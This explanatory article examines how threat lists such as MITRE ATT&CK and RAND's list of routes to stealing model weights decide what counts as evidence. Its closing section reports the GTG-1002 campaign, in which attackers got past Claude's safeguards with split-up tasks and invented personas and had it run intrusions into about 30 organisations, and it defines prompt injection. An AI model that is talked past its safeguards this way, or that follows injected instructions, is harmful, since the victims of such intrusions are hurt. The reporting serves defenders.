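# Evidence standards for threat lists: observed techniques and hypothesized attack routes

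## What threat lists are for and what can count as evidence

A threat list catalogues the ways attackers break into computer systems, or might do so. Companies, governments and research institutes compile them so that each defender does not have to work out the possibilities from scratch. A typical entry has a name, a description of what the attacker does and, often, advice on spotting or stopping it. The best-known list is MITRE ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE started in 2013 and, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updates twice a year.

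Compilers of threat lists differ in what they accept as an entry. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published by the US standards agency in 2012, defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation through its information systems. The definition does not require the event to have happened. NIST's sample list ranges from fake emails to false front companies that feed corrupted components into a supply chain, and NIST lets each organisation decide which entries are relevant to it.

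ATT&CK is mainly observation-based, meaning most of its entries rest on reports of real attacks. A forward-looking list also includes attacks that its compilers think possible or likely but that nobody has publicly recorded. The research organisation RAND (2024) compiled a list of this kind for the theft of AI models.

### Tactics, techniques, procedures and attack vectors

Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department gets a phishing email that seems to come from the IT help desk and links to a copy of the company's sign-in page. The clerk types in a username and password. The intruder signs in as the clerk, looks around the network, and then reads more passwords from the memory of a Windows machine, including an administrator's. The intruder uses that password to open the file server and copy the customer records.

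In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's short-term goal during an intrusion. For example, stealing an administrator's password falls under the tactic called credential access. A technique is a general method of achieving that goal, such as credential dumping, which means extracting passwords and similar secrets from where an operating system keeps them. A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, such as reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles sign-ins.

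A procedure is the particular way a named attacker or piece of malware carried out a technique. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into the LSASS process and scrape passwords from its memory. Every procedure in ATT&CK has been seen in a real attack on a real victim, not in a test or a laboratory.

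An attack vector is a distinct route by which an attacker can reach, access or copy a target. The email to the clerk is one, and RAND would class it as social engineering, the manipulation of people. A single vector may require several techniques. It may also have little to do with computers, since RAND's vectors include bribes, extortion and armed break-ins.

### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they encode what the model can do. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, as well as the work of collecting data and doing the research.

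To run a stolen model, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and it notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, which gives a defender a better chance of noticing or blocking the copying.

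A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. The thief can run the model on other machines, where the company cannot monitor its use or cut off access, and anyone with a copy can make more. Newer models will eventually make the stolen one less valuable, and a court may punish the thief, but neither recovers the copy. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model so far, and perhaps two, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

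### Kinds of evidence

RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. If nobody had yet built such a cable, what evidence could the editor of a threat list use to decide whether to include it?

The weakest evidence is reasoning from a design. Laptops accept commands from a keyboard plugged into the USB port, so a cable containing a tiny computer that poses as a keyboard should be able to type its own commands. This argument may be right, but it may also overlook something, such as a setting that blocks unfamiliar keyboards. Expert judgement is somewhat better, because people who have attacked or defended such systems know of obstacles and shortcuts that a diagram omits. But experts tend to agree least where the least evidence has been recorded. The specialists whom RAND interviewed mostly agreed about ordinary digital intrusions but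 differed widely about physical access, supply chains and human spying.

A laboratory demonstration, one form of what security researchers call a proof of concept, shows whether the attack can work. A researcher builds the cable and uses it to take over a laptop on a workbench. The attack might still depend on those conditions, since the researcher chose the laptop and could try as often as necessary. A demonstration on a realistic system removes much of this doubt. A red team, meaning testers whom a company hires to attack it, carries the cable past the company's usual guards and monitoring and tries to reach something valuable. Even if the red team succeeds, that does not prove that a criminal would use a $180 cable instead of a free email.

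Only reports of real use can show what attackers choose. In a confidential report, an investigator might tell the editor that a client found such a cable in a meeting room. Readers cannot check this, and the editor has to trust the investigator. A public report of real use is the strongest kind of evidence because other people can examine the reasoning and compare the case with their own, though the report can still be bad. Strom and colleagues suggest asking whether a source is consistent, whether it has been reliable before, whether its authors admit the gaps in their analysis, and whether anyone else corroborates it.

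The middle of this order is debatable. A carefully documented red-team exercise may deserve more trust than a second-hand story from an unnamed client. The ranking reflects only how confident a reader can be that attackers use an attack, and doesn't measure how much damage the attack would do.

*Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as attacks that somebody has used against the defender's own systems or others. It treats an exploit that works in a controlled environment as theory, along with a team's brainstorming. Theory still counts in its method, which sorts threats by whether they could happen and whether they have happened. An attack that could happen and has happened gets high priority. An attack gets medium priority if it could happen but has not, or if it has happened but the team believes its own system is immune.

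The grid works only if defenders know what has happened, and often they do not. Most of what they know comes from threat intelligence, the reports on attackers and their methods that security companies, governments and researchers produce. Strom and colleagues state that victims and investigators never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. RAND observes that most advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that settle into a network and stay there, go on for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed added that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record therefore covers common or clumsy attacks better than careful ones, and RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks. NIST notes that selected US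 agencies hold further threat events that are classified and available only to readers with a clearance and a need to know.

An absence of reports can mean that the available intelligence shows no attacks, or that there is no reliable intelligence. At least one standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for grading the severity of software flaws, treats these cases differently. According to docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a software library for the system, an assessor may grade a flaw "Unreported" if the available intelligence contains no sign of attacks or of public attack code. An assessor with no reliable intelligence must assume the worst case and score the flaw as if attackers were already exploiting it.

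### Two ways for a list to be wrong

The compilers of a threat list can leave out an attack that someone later uses, or they can carry one that nobody ever will.

When a threat list omits an attack route, the victims of that attack are harmed, and the earliest victims are harmed most because the attacks on them alert everyone else. The theft of model weights may harm more people. RAND argues for protecting weights partly because future models could matter to national security, in which case a theft would harm people who have no connection with the company that lost the model.

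A useless entry on a threat list wastes the money, staff time and attention of everyone who acts on it, and attention is usually in shorter supply. CSIAC's *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*, from a US Defense Department information centre, warns that listing every possible hazard can overwhelm the analysts of an organisation whose risk management is still immature. Precautions against the most capable attackers cost far more than analysing an entry. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models, says the upper levels of security would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A company that adopted all these measures to stop an attack that never came would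 have slowed its own research without benefit.

NIST treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. If an attack has a one in a hundred chance of happening over ten years and would cause $100,000 of damage, a defender should spend no more than about $1,000 on preventing it. If the same attack would cause $100 million of damage, the limit rises to about $1 million. A threat list for an asset whose loss would be large and irreversible can therefore justify including entries with weaker evidence. The weakest part of this calculation is the probability, which is a guess when the attack has no record.

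The mistakes also differ in how easily anyone can discover them. After a breach, investigators can check the list and see that the entry was missing. No comparable event reveals that an entry was useless. If ten years pass without a recorded attack, the attack may have been unrealistic, it may have happened without anyone noticing, or the precautions may have worked. Attackers may change their plans in response to the safeguards they see, which NIST calls threat shifting, so an attack may be missing from the record because defenders took it seriously.

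### Detection and design

Which mistake does more damage depends on what the defender is using the list for.

A detection team works from records of network activity, such as which programs started and which accounts signed in. A detection rule describes a pattern in those records, and software alerts an analyst when the pattern appears. To write the rule, the team has to know what traces the attack leaves. ATT&CK grew out of this work. MITRE ran a research project called FMX on a live part of its corporate network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. According to Strom and colleagues, the project's main measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?"

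Even a technique that attackers certainly use can make a poor alarm. The intruder who fooled the clerk might run ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, but technicians also run it whenever a connection fails. Strom and colleagues consider it excessive to alert on every use where people often run the command legitimately, and suggest that storing a record for later reference may be enough. A rule that looks only for ipconfig would also miss an intruder who got the same details through PowerShell. The team needs to know the specific procedures attackers use, and these come from real intrusions. Defenders can also write rules from a proof of concept, but they will be looking for traces of a researcher's version of the attack. A speculative entry creates continuing work for a detection team, because someone has to maintain the rule and review its false alarms.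 A missing entry is easier to fix, at least for teams that attackers have not yet reached, because they can add a rule once the first good report appears.

A team designing a data centre to last for years has no such second chance. It chooses the site, the walls and the suppliers long before it knows who will attack the building or how. Traces in a log matter less here than physical facts, such as how close an attacker must get and what equipment the attack requires. The team must also consider attacks that work only in a laboratory today but may become practical before the building closes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that think they might eventually need the highest levels of protection to start planning now for physical infrastructure, personnel security programmes and supply chain checks, because these have long lead times, even if full protection is years away.

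The same division exists in ordinary software. MITRE has kept a separate catalogue, CAPEC, which describes ways of exploiting known kinds of weakness in software and other systems. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison*, last reviewed in 2019, recommends CAPEC for modelling threats to an application and for training developers, and ATT&CK for defending networks and hunting for intruders. Schechter and colleagues combine both approaches in a worked example about a fictional ankle monitor that warns of strokes. The security team in the example first sketches every route to the patient's location data that it can think of, including routes nobody has used, then uses the record of real attacks to decide where to concentrate.

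In practice, people use whichever list is at hand. Strom and colleagues propose ATT&CK as an aid to deciding where to invest in defences, though they caution that it is not a checklist. A builder who relied on it alone would tend to miss attacks that nobody has reported. A monitoring team that tried to write an alert for every vector on RAND's list would find some alerts of little use, because the list includes military takeover, which a log entry would record too late to help.

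## How MITRE ATT&amp;CK admits, keeps and removes techniques

MITRE set up FMX in 2010. Its researchers assumed that intruders would eventually get into a network, and tried to shorten the time before a defender noticed them. In their exercises, one team played the intruders. If that team had invented its own attacks, a good score would have shown only that MITRE could catch attacks it had thought of itself. So the researchers categorized what known hacking groups had done, and the team copied those actions.

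Strom and colleagues date the first ATT&CK model to September 2013. It dealt mainly with Windows computers in company networks. MITRE released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE added Mac and Linux computers and mobile phones in 2017 and cloud services in 2019. In 2020 it added industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as water plants.

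This history explains why ATT&CK relies on records of real attacks and why it had an early gap. The first tactics mostly described intruders who wanted to steal information, and none covered attackers who wanted to destroy data or shut systems down. In 2019, four years after ATT&CK became public, MITRE added a tactic for these attacks, called Impact, citing the rise of ransomware and disk-wiping malware. The gap came from the list's scope, and a stricter or looser evidence rule would not have closed it.

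### Four categories of evidence

When someone proposes a technique, MITRE's editors look for what Strom and colleagues call empirical use, which the 2020 revision of their design paper divides into four categories.

A technique is "reported" if a public source describes real attackers using it. It is "reported, non-public" if the accounts of real use are confidential but the technique is public knowledge. For example, an investigator might tell MITRE privately that attackers stole a client's passwords using a method that researchers had already presented at a conference.

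"Underreported" techniques are those that attackers are probably using but nobody reports. The evidence may be circumstantial, and the people who hold it may be unable to share it without revealing where it came from or how they collected it. The editors decide whether to include such a technique based on how credible the source is.

"Unreported" means that no intelligence, public or confidential, shows an attacker using the technique. Strom and colleagues give the example of newly published research that red teams use, when nobody knows whether attackers do. The editors then consider how useful the technique would be to attackers and how likely attackers are to adopt it. Classifying this as empirical use is odd, since the editors are making a forecast.

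MITRE makes the forecast because it believes attackers read and copy published research. In its FAQ, MITRE adds that new techniques often appear in real attacks quickly.

Many descriptions of ATT&CK leave this category out. In a blog post on a 2026 release, the security company SCYTHE says that "ATT&CK doesn't add techniques based on speculation" and that additions are based on observed operations. SCYTHE then infers from the presence of two AI-related entries that attackers are already using those methods. That may be true of both, but their presence on the list doesn't prove it. Readers can check the procedure examples, the part of each entry where MITRE records who has used the technique and how.

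The mistake is easy to make because the design paper's abstract describes ATT&CK as "based on real-world observations". SCYTHE is also partly right. Strom and colleagues want to keep out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. The only unreported techniques they mention are ones that red teams already use, so someone has made them work. A technique inferred only from a design would have trouble getting in.

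ATT&CK files each technique under the tactics it serves, and the editors also have some freedom in choosing those tactics. A technique can have good evidence for one tactic and none for another, and Strom and colleagues allow the editors to consider whether a use is plausible even if data on it is unavailable. A technique recorded in many attacks may therefore appear under a tactic for which nobody has recorded it.

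ATT&CK has drawn on offensive research as well as incidents since at least 2018, when Strom and colleagues described both as sources in that year's edition. The 2020 revision added a passage on outside contributors, noting that red teamers may not be in a position to see real attacks but can explain how a technique works.

The rule appears to be the same today. In its FAQ, MITRE names public threat intelligence and incident reports as its main source, and says it also uses public research on new techniques that closely match what attackers commonly do. The FAQ omits the four categories but refers readers to Strom and colleagues' design paper, which MITRE still offers for download as an authoritative source. However, the FAQ is weak evidence of current practice because parts of it are out of date. It lists only the Enterprise and Mobile parts of ATT&CK, omitting the part on industrial control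 systems.

### Which sources count

A technique's entry names the groups and malware that have used it. MITRE wants a public source for each use so that readers can trace and judge the claim. Security company blogs are common sources. Strom and colleagues also accept personal blogs and Twitter posts if the editors consider them reliable, and prefer an original report to a secondhand summary.

MITRE does not base its threat intelligence on leaked or classified information from any company or government. This rule probably excludes some detailed evidence about state operations, which governments tend to classify.

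This is consistent with ATT&CK's willingness to consider confidential reports. A company that privately describes an attack on its own network is sharing its own information, and it can often remove the sensitive details and still explain the technique. Such a report can help the technique get onto the list, but it cannot serve as a procedure example because readers could not look it up.

Strom and colleagues ask about a source's reasoning, such as whether the analysis makes "leaps" that the evidence does not support. They also ask whether analysts widely use and respect the source, and whether it contains spelling or grammatical errors. Reputation and presentation are quick to check, but judging sources by them favours established companies with editors. A careful investigator writing in a second language might make spelling errors, and a polished report can be wrong.

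Editors also have to avoid adding details that a good report doesn't include. Suppose a report describes malware contacting its operators over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. An analyst might record port 80, the numbered network channel that HTTP usually uses, but Strom and colleagues warn against assuming this because attackers sometimes choose other ports. If the report does specify an unusual port, such as 8088, the same traffic counts as an example of two techniques, using web protocols and using a non-standard port. Adding up procedure examples across ATT&CK would therefore overcount the attacks behind them.

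### Why SQL injection has no entry of its own

Even a very common attack may not get a separate entry. Strom and colleagues ask whether the proposed technique differs from existing ones in what it achieves, how it works, who uses it and what it requires. They also ask whether defenders would need different means to detect or prevent it. The paper gives two examples with different outcomes.

In process injection, an attacker hides malicious code inside a harmless program that is already running. Many hacking groups use this method. It differs from related methods, which usually leave a new file on the disk or start a new program. Detecting it reliably requires live monitoring of what running programs do to each other. Strom and colleagues conclude that process injection deserves its own ATT&CK entry, with its variants as sub-techniques.

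Strom and colleagues decide against giving SQL injection its own entry in ATT&CK. In this attack, someone types database commands into a form on a website, such as a search box, and the database carries them out if the site's programmers were careless. Strom and colleagues call it a predominant weakness across many kinds of web application and accept that attackers use it to break into public web servers. But ATT&CK already has a technique called Exploit Public-Facing Application, which covers attacks on faulty software that anyone on the internet can reach, and the many forms of SQL injection do not differ fundamentally in how defenders detect or prevent them. They therefore treat SQL injection as a detail within that technique and refer readers to other catalogues, including CAPEC, for the specifics.

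An intruder already inside a network could also use SQL injection to move from one machine to another. Strom and colleagues mention this possibility in their analysis but found few reports of it, and their conclusion covers only break-ins from outside.

A reader who searched the technique names for "SQL injection" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that ATT&CK ignores it. The example also shows that the number of entries is a poor measure of how many attacks the list covers. MITRE could double that number by dividing techniques more finely, without learning anything new about attackers.

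### When a list is not an ATT&CK model

The "unreported" category lets in individual techniques but does not justify a whole list of them. Strom and colleagues consider applying their method to building automation, the systems that control things like heating and doors. There might be little or no intelligence on attacks, either because nobody collects and reports it or because no attackers operate there. The compilers would then have to rely heavily on theory and on what red teams had tried.

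Strom and colleagues consider such a list valid and potentially useful, but they would not call it an ATT&CK model. They say the same of a well-supported list that covers something other than attacks on computer networks, such as AMITT, a catalogue of disinformation methods that the Credibility Coalition built using ATT&CK's method.

They do not specify what share of a list's entries can be theoretical before the name no longer applies. ATT&CK's share would be a natural benchmark, but MITRE does not report it.

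### How much of the list rests on recorded attacks

MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for version 20 (October 2026), gives the size of each part of the list. In ATT&CK, "software" includes both malware and legitimate programs that attackers misuse, and a "campaign" is a connected set of intrusions.

| Part of ATT&CK v20 | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Groups | Software | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
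| Enterprise | 227 | 479 | 178 | 842 | 57 |
| Mobile | 78 | 47 | 20 | 128 | 3 |
| Industrial control systems | 78 | 26 | 14 | 25 | 10 |

Anyone could count the techniques that have no procedure example in the machine-readable data that MITRE publishes, but the count would exaggerate how many techniques nobody has seen in use. When a report is specific enough to match a sub-technique, the editors attach the example only to that sub-technique, so the broader technique may have no examples of its own. Reports about attackers whom nobody has named usually appear as references in an entry's description, not among its examples. A technique that MITRE admitted on confidential evidence may also have no example that MITRE can publish. A reader who finds nothing under "Procedure Examples" should therefore check the description and the sub-techniques before calling the entry theoretical.

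The table shows that the evidence is much thinner for some domains than for others. Enterprise has about 1.5 groups, campaigns and pieces of software for every technique or sub-technique, Mobile has 1.2, and industrial control systems have about 0.5. This is a crude measure, because one busy group can supply examples for dozens of entries. Still, ATT&CK's evidence on industrial systems comes from 14 groups, 25 pieces of software and 10 campaigns, so a few new reports could change it considerably.

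The thinness partly reflects what people report. Strom and colleagues note that reports of attacks by persistent groups are scarcer for Linux and Mac than for Windows. MITRE therefore accepts reports of more ordinary attacks on Linux and Mac, provided the techniques resemble what persistent groups typically do. If it had strictly applied its usual preference for such groups, it would have had little to say about those systems. In its FAQ, MITRE still specifically asks for Mac and Linux contributions.

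MITRE's own choices add to the unevenness. Its profiles of attackers concentrate on persistent, targeted groups, although they include some financially motivated ones. When asked why a group is missing, MITRE says that it tries to include most threat reporting "but can only get to so much".

A long list of procedure examples shows that many attackers have used a technique, but it doesn't measure how common the technique is relative to others. Attackers may use another technique just as often on machines that nobody monitors, or against victims who don't report attacks. Strom and colleagues say unreported incidents would be valuable partly because they can supply statistics on how widely attackers use each technique.

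### Releases and revisions

MITRE publishes a main release of ATT&CK each spring and autumn, with smaller revisions in between. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes for version 19, dates that release to 28 April. Version 19.2 followed in August and version 20 on 13 October.

The Enterprise list had 219 techniques in April 2018. Four years later, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2022), version 11 had only 191, but it also had 386 sub-techniques, a level that did not exist in 2018. MITRE had moved many narrow techniques under broader ones. For example, the misuse of Rundll32, a Windows program, went from a technique to a sub-technique of Signed Binary Proxy Execution. More recent growth has been modest. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 216 Enterprise techniques and 475 sub-techniques in version 18, and the list gained 11 techniques and four sub-techniques over the following year.

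Each entry has its own version number. MITRE raises the first part when it changes the entry's name or scope, and the second when it makes smaller changes, such as adding a procedure example or new advice on detection. A defender can expect a technique to mean the same thing after its entry goes from 1.2 to 1.3, but a change from 1.2 to 2.0 is a reason to check whether existing alarms still match it.

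Keeping up with changes to ATT&CK takes users considerable work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025) that most tools built on ATT&CK stay tied to the version that was current when they were developed, so each release makes them more outdated. The centre and several large companies, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, have updated a set of tools that show users what changed.

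Outsiders now also have a more formal say in changes to ATT&CK. MITRE has created an advisory council with members from government, universities, security vendors and organisations that use the list, Kovacs (2025) reports in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*.

MITRE revokes an entry when another one replaces it, and deprecates an entry that it withdraws without a replacement. A deprecated entry disappears from the website's main table and menus but stays in the downloadable data. MITRE also keeps old versions of the whole list.

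Strom and colleagues say that MITRE may deprecate an entry when it is "no longer beneficial to track", and they give combining ideas and removing unnecessary entries as possible reasons. They set no time limit for removing a technique that has no new reports, although their wording is broad enough to allow removal on those grounds. Much of the evidence is old, and some entries still cite attacks from 2013.

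### Two mobile techniques that came back

MITRE has recently restored two mobile techniques that it had deprecated years earlier. The record does not support the view that MITRE removed them because attackers seemed to have stopped using them, so they are not good evidence about the downsides of pruning a list.

Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means covers harmful phone apps that reach victims from outside the official app stores. A criminal might text a victim a link to a fake parcel-tracking app. The technique last appeared in version 11, which MITRE replaced in October 2022, and returned four years later in version 20. MITRE announced the return in the v20 notes but didn't explain it there.

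The restored entry, MITRE's *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means* (2018), has 36 procedure examples. Of these, 33 cite reports published between 2013 and 2020, and MITRE's retrieval dates show that it had collected all those reports by February 2021. MITRE therefore had ample evidence of real use when it dropped the entry, so reorganisation is a more likely cause than a lack of evidence. Version 11 included a trial version of the Mobile list, rebuilt around sub-techniques, and the entry disappeared during that change. MITRE gives no reason for the removal in the notes, although it explains two changes to Enterprise entries there as a way "to better reflect adversary behavior".

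Attackers kept using the technique while it was off the list. The other three examples cite reports published during those four years. In January 2023, researchers described how the StrongPity group spread Android spyware through a website impersonating a real one. An August 2024 report covered NGate, which steals cash by relaying contactless payment signals and spread partly through fake banking sites. A March 2025 report described KoSpy, North Korean spyware available from an unofficial app store.

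An analyst reading these reports at the time would not have found the technique in the current Mobile list. The analyst could have filed the attacks under something else, such as phishing, and MITRE's records do not show that the missing entry led to a successful attack. The more definite loss was the guidance MITRE now gives defenders, which is to look for an app package that arrives through a browser, a message or an unofficial store and then check whether the same phone installs it. That guidance matters because MITRE considers the technique hard to prevent, as it abuses normal phone features.

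The other restored technique, Abuse Accessibility Features, was absent for longer. Android's accessibility features help people with disabilities by, for example, letting an app read the screen or press buttons for the user. Malware with permission to use these features can read passwords or approve its own requests. According to Kovacs, MITRE deprecated the technique in version 7. It returned in version 18, in October 2025, after missing eleven main releases, which would span more than five years at the normal pace. MITRE again announces the return without explaining it or the removal.

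In this case, MITRE may plausibly have been tidying up its entries, because the technique overlaps with others. MITRE's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017) notes that the Keylogging entry also describes one of the technique's methods, recording what the user types. *Input Capture*, which contains the Keylogging entry, describes how malware uses the accessibility features to record typing. *Input Injection*, which covers malware that taps and types in the user's place, recommends limiting which apps may use the features.

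This split helps a team that wants to detect one behaviour. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to let employees grant the permission at all, because a single permission enables all of these attacks. MITRE lists eight pieces of malware under the restored entry. One of them, FluBot, used accessibility features to steal login details, resist removal and send text messages that spread it to other phones.

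A third mobile technique, MITRE's *Deliver Malicious App via Authorized App Store*, covers harmful apps that get into the official stores. It still carries a deprecation warning, and the v20 release notes do not mention restoring it. The warning does not necessarily mean that attackers have stopped using this route or that the stores have blocked it. The sources for the restored entry on unofficial delivery include a 2019 report on a malicious advertising campaign in Google Play and a 2020 report on a new variant of the Joker malware that had got into the same store.

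## AI-run intrusions and the gap in ATT&amp;CK, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, a hacking group used an AI agent to do most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions, such as running commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-1002 and believes it worked for the Chinese state. Underhill (2025) reports in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* that Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign that month. Anthropic made it public in November. MITRE dates its ATT&CK releases, so we can measure how long it took to update ATT&CK to cover this kind of attack.

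The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can operate a computer, and connected it to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to tools. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attacks into small tasks and using invented personas.

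Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, broke into several, collected passwords and other credentials, and used them to reach more machines. A report in the AI Incident Database's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025) puts the AI's share of the work at 80% to 90%, with people choosing the targets and overseeing the key steps.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

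Seven months later, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with other people who had misused Claude. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK.

The researchers summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Most accounts (69%) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing malware or other tools. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network.

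Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. Guru and colleagues add these numbers instead of multiplying them, so that someone who writes working malware but has no known victim still gets a score. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

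All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers were looking for techniques, and the summaries could easily have omitted behaviour that did not resemble one. The researchers found no ATT&CK entry for orchestration, in which an AI links the stages of an attack, decides in real time what to do next, and acts without waiting for a person.

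The study covers only what Anthropic could see of its own users. It leaves out attackers who used other models and those Anthropic failed to catch. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then broke into a network without it would appear only as a malware writer. Many of the observations would also not meet ATT&CK's standard for a procedure, since people can ask for malware and never use it. Anthropic anonymised the accounts, so outsiders can't check individual cases.

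Still, a victim could rarely supply this information. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) consider Anthropic's data the clearest public account so far of what attackers ask AI models to do. They point out that most of the activity takes place on the attackers' own machines, where defenders cannot see it.

### Why GTG-1002 looked ordinary

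GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, across 13 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a profile similar to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Across the study, the number of techniques had only a weak linear correlation with the risk score (0.27).

A technique count records how many kinds of action an attacker took. Suppose one intruder spends a week scanning a company's network, stealing a password and signing in to a server. Another has an AI agent do the same things to 30 companies in an afternoon. Both have used three techniques. The count leaves out the speed, the number of victims and who made the decisions.

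Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration made GTG-1002 so dangerous. That is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it because the formula doesn't measure orchestration directly. The closest component adds points for interfaces that can automate actions, but 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so those points hardly set GTG-1002 apart. The formula also gives higher scores for clear intent and serious harm, so a suspected state group that had broken into government systems might have scored highly even if people had typed every command.

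The description of the attack itself is better evidence. In most of the accounts, Claude helped build something that a person would use later, but GTG-1002 let Claude search a victim's internal network, choose what to examine, and adapt when it encountered systems nobody had anticipated. A person still directed the final copying of data out of the network.

### What version 19 added

MITRE included the campaign in version 19 of ATT&CK, on 28 April 2026. Its profile lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, four fewer than Anthropic counted. All but one of the 26 were in ATT&CK before version 19. The data file behind the profile, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites Anthropic's November 2025 report.

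The profile describes the agents as working "with minimal human involvement", so readers will learn about the orchestration. But ATT&CK has no separate technique for it that MITRE could attach to the next such campaign.

Version 19 also added LAMEHUG, malware associated with APT28. Hermes Codex's *Decoding the MITRE ATT&CK v19 Update* (2026) describes it as the first documented malware to query a language model during a live operation. The evidence in MITRE's *LAMEHUG (S9035)* includes a report from July 2025.

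The evidence for the new techniques is more varied. In Query Public AI Services, an attacker asks a chatbot to identify targets, research their staff or find contact details. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) has two procedure examples, both involving real groups. Kimsuky used language models to find think tanks and experts to target, and APT42 used them to search for official email addresses. The sources are a Microsoft report from February 2024 and a Google report from February 2026.

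Generate Content covers making text, images, sound or video for use in an attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* reproduces the technique's references, which are uneven. The main entry cites only an undated explainer on AI-generated content. The sub-technique for audio and video has stronger sources: a Google threat report from November 2025, the FBI's internet crime report for 2025, and a 2022 Europol report on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. The sub-technique for written material, such as fake job advertisements, cites the same Google report and a guide to AI phishing.

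Generate Content is the only new technique in the GTG-1002 profile, and it fits loosely. The technique's description is mostly about deceiving people through false identities, fraud or influence campaigns. MITRE applied it to notes that Claude automatically kept on the attack's progress, which were not meant to deceive the victims.

Two further additions involve AI only in part. A new sub-technique describes hiding malicious code in invisible characters and mentions that attackers can hide instructions to an AI system in the same way. Its sources include several 2025 reports on malware, and separate articles support the point about AI. MITRE also created a broad Social Engineering technique, which mentions AI-assisted phone calls among many kinds of manipulation. This was largely a reorganisation, since the technique absorbed the existing entries on impersonation and faked email senders.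 Its sources range from a 2024 report on a named group to general guides by security companies.

Version 19 made part of Anthropic's study out of date before it appeared. About 55% of the accounts had used Impair Defenses, a technique that covers disabling security software. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), MITRE revoked that technique, merged part of it into a new one, renumbered the rest, and split the tactic it belonged to. Guru and colleagues published their results five weeks later, still using the old categories.

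### What version 20 added

MITRE announces new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in its notes for version 20 but does not list the evidence for them. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees marks nine techniques and sub-techniques as new, including Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection.

In a prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system instructions that its owner would not want it to follow. The attacker may type them in directly or deliver them indirectly, by hiding them in something the system will read, such as a web page. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) showed that the indirect form could work against applications built on language models. MITRE had already listed it, under *Indirect*, in ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems with monthly releases. A defender who used only ATT&CK would have missed it because MITRE divided the subject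 between its lists.

These entries do not fill the gap that Anthropic identified. Prompt injection is an attack on an AI system, whereas GTG-1002 used an AI system to attack other people's computers. The two can overlap, but a company that has no AI can still be the victim of an AI-run intrusion.

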